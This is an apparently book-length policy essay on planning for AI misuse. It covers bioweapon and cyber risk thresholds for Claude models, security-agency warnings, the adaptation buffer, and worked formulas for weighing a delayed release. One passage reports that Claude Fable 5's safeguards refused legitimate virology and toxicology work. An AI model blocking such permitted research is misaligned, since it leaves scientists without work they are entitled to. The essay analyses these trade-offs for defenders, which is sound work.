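Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were. It was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered. Aum failed more because it lacked judgement and practice than because it had read too little, so a faster literature review would probably not have saved its programme.

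### Anthropic's two thresholds

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it explained that it divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-1 therefore mostly concerns dormant actors who lack knowledge, while CB-2 concerns well-resourced actors who lack a few exceptional people.

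| Model | Date in 2026 | Judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Not reached, but much less clear than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Not reached; only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Not reached; modest improvement in expert tests |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as CB-1. According to the card, the model falls short of CB-2 because it still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

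These decisions do not require evidence of attacks. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, after the model's test results improved. This is a sensible way to handle a danger that takes years to appear, but much then depends on where the threshold is set and who judges whether a model has reached it.

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version covers only models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet. In June, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly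 uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such a model might well have met the old threshold.

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the results but criticised the method. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* accepted that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but noted that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had also not disclosed any outside check of this judgement, although it had sought one for other risks. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 too, but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He doubted that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

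Safeguards based on these thresholds hinder legitimate scientists, because the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. Anthropic greatly reduced Fable 5's biology blocks in August, but the model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Biomedical researchers can apply for the less restricted model, Mythos 5.2, through a vetting programme (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

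### Why slow uptake is limited comfort

A lack of hands-on skill delays novices, but trained scientists already have that skill. In September, Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have helped develop such weapons. Ground News reported five cases in *Anthropic Blocks Scientists Tied to States in AI-Assisted Pathogen Research*, including work intended for a military research institute. Anthropic could not tell whether the research was hostile, because a vaccine project can look much the same. The cases show that people with laboratory training are asking AI models dangerous questions, but they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

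Past failures are also a small and incomplete sample. Bleek knew of only two non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, or to use anthrax: Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Aum's programme might never have become public if the cult had not later attacked the subway. Other groups could have failed without the public finding out, or given up before they tried anything. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, but the failures of incompetent people are weak evidence of what a competent person could do.

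The strongest reason for concern is how much harm a single successful attack could do. A David Ignatius column, quoted in CNAS (2011), compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded. An infectious disease could spread far beyond where it was released, and no software update can protect the people exposed. Even if a vaccine exists, someone has to manufacture it and give it to millions of people. A low P is therefore much less reassuring when h could be enormous.

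The delay still helps if defenders use it. An attacker who needs a model's help for months gives its developer many chances to notice and close the account, whereas a software attack may be over within hours. A group with an open-weight model would face no such check, even during a project that lasted years. If no attack occurred in the first year after the model's release, that would be very weak evidence that no such project had begun.

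Aum's neighbours gave the police such a chance in 1993, when they complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later.

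## How to plan for the first day

Security agencies advise organisations to prepare as though attackers will have a powerful new model almost at once. Some researchers who study how technology spreads think new capabilities change society more slowly than that, and they want governments to put less effort into restricting models and more into withstanding attacks. The two views differ less on timing than they seem to, and a planner can use both.

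### Why security agencies don't count on a delay

Three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would be many months behind the best models. Researchers had already used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's methods for finding flaws. In British tests, Mythos Preview had kept improving as testers gave it more computing power, which suggests that an attacker with enough time and money could get better results from any model.

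Other agencies agreed. In April the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that new models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) told business leaders to assume that breaches would occur. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter in August. Some signatories profit from selling AI and security products, but the government agencies had reached much the same conclusion without that motive.

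These warnings are advice to plan for an attack on the day of a release, not predictions that one will happen then. The case for planning this way is strong because trying an attack takes little effort and a few groups are always ready. Botnets were exploiting the Log4Shell vulnerability about three hours after a tweet disclosed it. A hospital that prepares for the first day loses little if attackers take six months, since it should have been patching faster anyway, but one that counts on six months may lose its records if attackers need only a day.

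The rule is a weaker guide for a developer or government deciding whether to hold a model back, because holding it back also keeps it from everyone else. The Australian agency also thought running a model as good as the best ones was still too expensive for most individuals, though it expected this to change quickly.

### Why some researchers put resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the other position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took time to transform society. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much economic effect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still held that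 the pace of AI's effects would depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, although they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can skip the "slow process of organizational adoption", so slow adoption by organizations does not mean attackers will be slow too. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from an attack.

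They may even concede too much, because attackers have delays too, although these are shorter and vary much more than a large company's. A criminal gang doesn't have to satisfy a regulator, but it does have to organise itself. Clop seems to have run its campaigns one at a time, and a Chinese-linked espionage group never managed to build the agent it had designed with Gemini.

Kapoor and Narayanan differ from many security planners mainly over restricting models. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, burdens people who did not cause them and bypasses normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted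 to permanently stop an AI capability from spreading would therefore have to keep adding controls, first on open-weight models and then perhaps on researchers. But they place voluntary testing before release near the mild end of their scale, and they think it could give defenders useful time if governments do it well.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the history of automatic tools for finding software flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, yet defenders ended up using them to make software safer. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those tools mostly find crashes and leave a skilled person to build the exploit, while the newest AI models can find the flaw and build the exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall that teenagers brought down major shopping sites in the internet's early years, and they expect schools, hospitals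 and power grids to be at real risk this time.

Their plan is weak in practice because resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, and they admit that the US government is bad at coordinating such work. A developer with a release next month has to plan for hospitals as they are now.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a way to combine the two positions. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. A government can track whoever has the best model by watching the few companies with enough computing power to train it. To keep everyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, it has to restrict cheaper and cheaper computers, because the cost of matching a capability falls quickly once someone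 has achieved it. She compares this to a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Attacking a power grid and making a known pathogen are both fixed abilities, so controls on them will wear out. Toner therefore treats the time before they do as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it:

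buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

A head start is usually shorter than the buffer, because it begins only when defenders get the model. With Mythos Preview, defenders had about seven months before an open-weight model of similar ability appeared. But OpenAI was already planning for models with "high" cyber capability in December 2025. If that counts as a clear forecast, the buffer was about 11 months, and any organisation that waited until Mythos Preview was announced in April lost four of those months.

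The buffer can be longer if the capability spreads later or if people forecast it sooner. Toner favours both, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models closed for a while. Better forecasting places no burden on ordinary users. She suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not a specialist in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

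In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more companies build advanced models, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They wanted society to adapt as well, which leaves room for some restrictions.

The buffer could also end suddenly. Toner worries that someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In later guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate described one such technique, the "harness", which is software that coordinates several AI tools and can get strong results from widely available ones. ARTEX is a harness because it has no model of its own, so a planner who watched only for new models would have missed it.

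### Building a threat model

A threat model describes who might misuse a new AI model, how they would do it and what obstacles they face. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write down their assumptions, such as the skills an attack requires and which attackers they are considering, so others can check them. The next step is to list the actors and work out what limits each one.

| Actor | Main limit | Evidence on delay |
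|---|---|---|
| State hackers | A reason to strike, and sometimes access to foreign models | Two months at most with ARTEX, perhaps only days |
| Botnet operators | An exploit that works on many targets | About three hours with Log4Shell |
| Extortion groups | Staff, and victims who will pay | Clop probably held its MOVEit exploit for three or four months |
| Novices who want a biological weapon | Practical laboratory skill | AI made no significant difference in an eight-week trial |

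A new model helps hostile actors only if it removes one of the limits on what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends breaking an attack into steps and looking for those where AI help would be essential or very useful, because safeguards should target those steps.

For each actor, the planner then estimates the chance that it gets usable access and the delay before its first attack. An actor might get access by defeating the safeguards, using someone else's account or waiting for an open-weight model. The delay should be a range, because the known delays are only upper limits.

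Tests can replace some of the guesswork. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility means whether the model can do the harmful task at all. Testers try to make it do that task or a very similar harmless one. A failure proves little, because a better prompt or an extra tool may work later. It is therefore safer to count a near miss as a success if ordinary improvements could make the attempt succeed.

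Performance covers the model's uplift, cost and reliability. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. The result alarmed policymakers, but the exercise had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. For cyberattacks, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing a model with specialised software, one expert using that software, or a whole team. The comparison should suit the actor, since a tool that greatly helps a novice may not help a state at all.

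After release, the planner can record what people do with the model, who they are and how often they do it. Predictions often turn out to be wrong at this stage. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the real problem was criminals using encryption to hide. Terrorists might likewise use a chatbot to plan the timing of an attack and never ask it about chemistry. When this happens, testers should test the model again for abilities they had not considered.

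### From test results to a decision

Companies usually decide what to do about a model by checking whether it has crossed a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the cyber thresholds of leading developers and found that most were yes-or-no tests with vague terms such as "meaningful" help. Many frameworks also compare a new model with existing AI models, so the danger can grow through a series of small steps that each look acceptable.

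They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor, such as the quality of the malicious code a model writes, has a range of possible values and a probability for each. Arrows show which factors affect others, so new evidence about one factor changes the estimates for the rest.

The basic calculation is simple. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a hostile group is misusing its model. Its monitoring system raises an alarm in 60% of months with misuse and in 10% of months without it. After an alarm, the chance of misuse is

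(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

After a quiet month, the estimated probability of misuse falls from 20% to 10%. But if the system noticed misuse in only 15% of the months when it occurred, a quiet month would lower the estimate only to 19%. A lack of reported attacks is therefore very weak evidence that open-weight models aren't being misused, because their developers can't monitor them.

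A full network needs far more numbers than this, and many of them don't exist. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree, that industry reports may exaggerate some threats and that a network goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. They also think society should decide how much risk to tolerate, since statistics can't settle that question. Even a small network is useful because it forces a developer to state what evidence would change its mind.

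It helps to agree before the release on what will happen when the evidence does change. A developer might choose triggers like these:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Testers find a bypass that gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere | Pause the affected ability and warn other developers |
| The estimated chance of serious misuse passes 50% | Tighten account checks and alert likely victims |
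| An open-weight model reaches the same ability | Give many more defenders access |
| Most critical systems have installed the patches | Release the model earlier than planned |

The last two triggers loosen controls. Without triggers of this kind, a temporary restriction can easily continue after it has stopped protecting anyone.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is choosing between a public release and defender-first access. It can estimate the number of attacks before defences are ready as

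expected attacks = sum over groups of n × q × r × max(0, D − L)

For each type of attacker, n is the number of groups, q is the chance that a group gets usable access, and r is the number of attacks a day by a group with access. L is the attackers' delay in days, and D is the number of days from public release until defences are ready. The last term is the number of days a group has to attack, which is zero if defences are ready before the group is. All the inputs below are invented.

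| Type of attacker | n | q | r | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Criminals | 40 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 |

If D is 60, the result is

states: 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (60 − 2) = 116

criminals: 40 × 0.3 × 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 72

for a total of 188 attacks. Now suppose defenders get the model 30 days before everyone else and make full use of the time, so that D falls to 30. States still manage 56 attacks, but the criminals manage none, because defences are ready by the time they are.

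Early access can also leak. If one state group gets the model on the first day of the head start, its access is certain and it has 58 days to attack, so it carries out 29 attacks. The other four state groups carry out about 45, so the total is about 74. That is 18 more than without the leak, but the head start still prevents 114 of the original 188.

However, the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm. If an attack by a state did ten times as much damage as one by criminals, the leaked head start would reduce total damage by about 40%, compared with a 61% reduction in the number of attacks.

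Changing the other inputs shows which ones matter most.

| Scenario | Attacks without a head start | Attacks with 30 days' head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 188 | 56 |
| Criminals need 7 days instead of 30 | 243 | 111 |
| Defences take 180 days instead of 60 | 716 | 584 |

The head start prevents 132 attacks in every row, because the two types of attacker together make 4.4 attacks a day once both are active. That is 70% of the attacks with the original inputs, but only 18% when organisations take 180 days to get ready.

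Patching faster has the same effect in the formula as a longer head start, since both reduce D. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience, especially since an organisation that learns to patch quickly will also be safer when the next model arrives. But improving a hospital's patching may take years, while a developer can offer a head start straight away. If defenders do nothing during the 30-day head start, though, D is still 60 when the model comes out, and the same 188 attacks happen a month later.

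The formula has other weaknesses. It assumes that all defenders become ready on the same day and that attacks then stop, but some organisations never patch. The number of groups is also mostly guesswork. With 400 criminal groups instead of 40, the total without a head start would be 836. The formula is therefore better for comparing plans than for predicting how many attacks will occur.

### When one success is enough

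For a biological attack or a long national blackout, a single success could matter more than hundreds of failures. If n actors each have an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as the chance of a leak:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 actors independently has a 0.1% chance of exploiting the capability on the first day, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. So exploitation can be likely even when any one actor is very unlikely to attempt it.

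The result is very sensitive to p. If each actor's chance were 0.01%, the total would be about 10%. To keep the total below 5%, each actor's chance would have to be less than one in 19,000, which is too small for any practical trial to measure. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success.

The assumption that actors succeed or fail independently is even weaker. All 1,000 might use the same model, face the same safeguards and fail at the same laboratory step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model removes the main obstacle, giving each actor a 1% chance of success. Otherwise, nobody can succeed. Each actor's average chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success is now about 10% instead of 63%. If the model does remove the obstacle, however, we should expect about ten actors to succeed. Treating the actors as independent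 can exaggerate the chance of at least one disaster and understate the chance of several at once.

A shared obstacle is also a good place to put a defence. For example, if everyone who wants to build a virus has to order synthetic DNA, better screening of those orders reduces p for all of them, whichever model they use.

### What waiting costs

Each day of delay also takes something away from people who would have used the model for ordinary work. A head start of t days is worth its cost if

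A × P × h > t × B

where A is the number of attacks it prevents, P the chance that each would have succeeded, h the harm from a success and B the daily benefit that legitimate users lose. B is less than the full value of the new model, because people can keep using the old one.

In the worked example, A is 132 and t is 30. If 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs $2 million (also invented values), the head start prevents $13.2 million in harm, or $440,000 a day. If a million people would each gain more than 44 cents a day from the new model, the delay costs more than it saves.

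That calculation uses an average, but a few attacks do far more damage than the rest. The MOVEit campaign alone may have cost more than $1 billion. If a 30-day head start reduced the chance of one such campaign by five percentage points, it would be worth another $50 million, nearly four times as much as preventing all the ordinary attacks. The case for delaying a release therefore depends mainly on rare, severe harm, which is the hardest kind to estimate.

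The developer can also use the calculation to decide when to stop waiting. During the first 30 days, each extra day of head start prevents 4.4 attacks. After that the criminals are shut out, so each extra day prevents only two attacks, both by states, and saves $200,000. If legitimate users lose $300,000 a day, the developer should wait 30 days and then release, unless it has a specific reason to fear something much worse.

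Restrictions mostly affect people who pose no danger. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on companies cut off the public in order to stop a small number of attackers. The people who lose access include some defenders, such as a small security firm that isn't on the early-access list. A narrower restriction does less harm. Claude Fable 5's classifiers, for example, allowed most ordinary work.

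### Choices for developers, defenders and governments

A developer should estimate these numbers before it chooses a release date, and use the head start to shorten D, starting with the most widely used software. It can also describe an expected capability months before the model is ready, which lengthens the adaptation buffer without delaying the release.

Open weights need a stricter test because the developer can't undo the release. If q rises to 1 for both states and criminals, the original total of 188 attacks becomes 385. The developer also has to consider that later harnesses and improvements could make the same weights more dangerous a year after release. But if other open-weight models can already do the same things, a release adds little risk, and holding the model back mostly hurts legitimate users.

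Organisations that defend their own systems can't control who gets a model, but they can find their own D by measuring how long their last urgent patch took to reach every machine. They will need to shorten that time. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Britain's NCSC warned in May that AI would uncover many old flaws in quick succession, leaving organisations with a surge of urgent updates.

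Some equipment will never get a patch, as the NCSC's Paul Chichester pointed out in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. An organisation can disconnect those machines from the internet or separate them from the rest of its network. There is some evidence that separating machines works against AI. The Australian Signals Directorate noted that in Britain's tests, Mythos Preview often got stuck where the network was divided, particularly between office computers and industrial equipment, and needed extra prompting to continue.

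The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also recommend limiting who can reach critical systems, replacing unsupported software and rehearsing the response to a break-in. None of this requires early access to a new model. The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations can strengthen their defences with AI tools already widely available. In August, the directorate updated its guidance for boards to include the risk of relying on an AI provider, which Fable 5's withdrawal had made clear in June.

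Governments can do the most for organisations that are too small or too poor to follow this advice. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who find flaws in products that don't come from the big technology companies. They also want better tracking of dangerous biological materials. When governments do restrict a model, a firm end date like the one De Mooy proposed would limit the burden on legitimate users.

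Money spent on slow organisations could achieve more than another few weeks of restricted access. In the worked example, cutting the time that defences take from 180 days to 90 would prevent 396 attacks, three times as many as the 30-day head start would.
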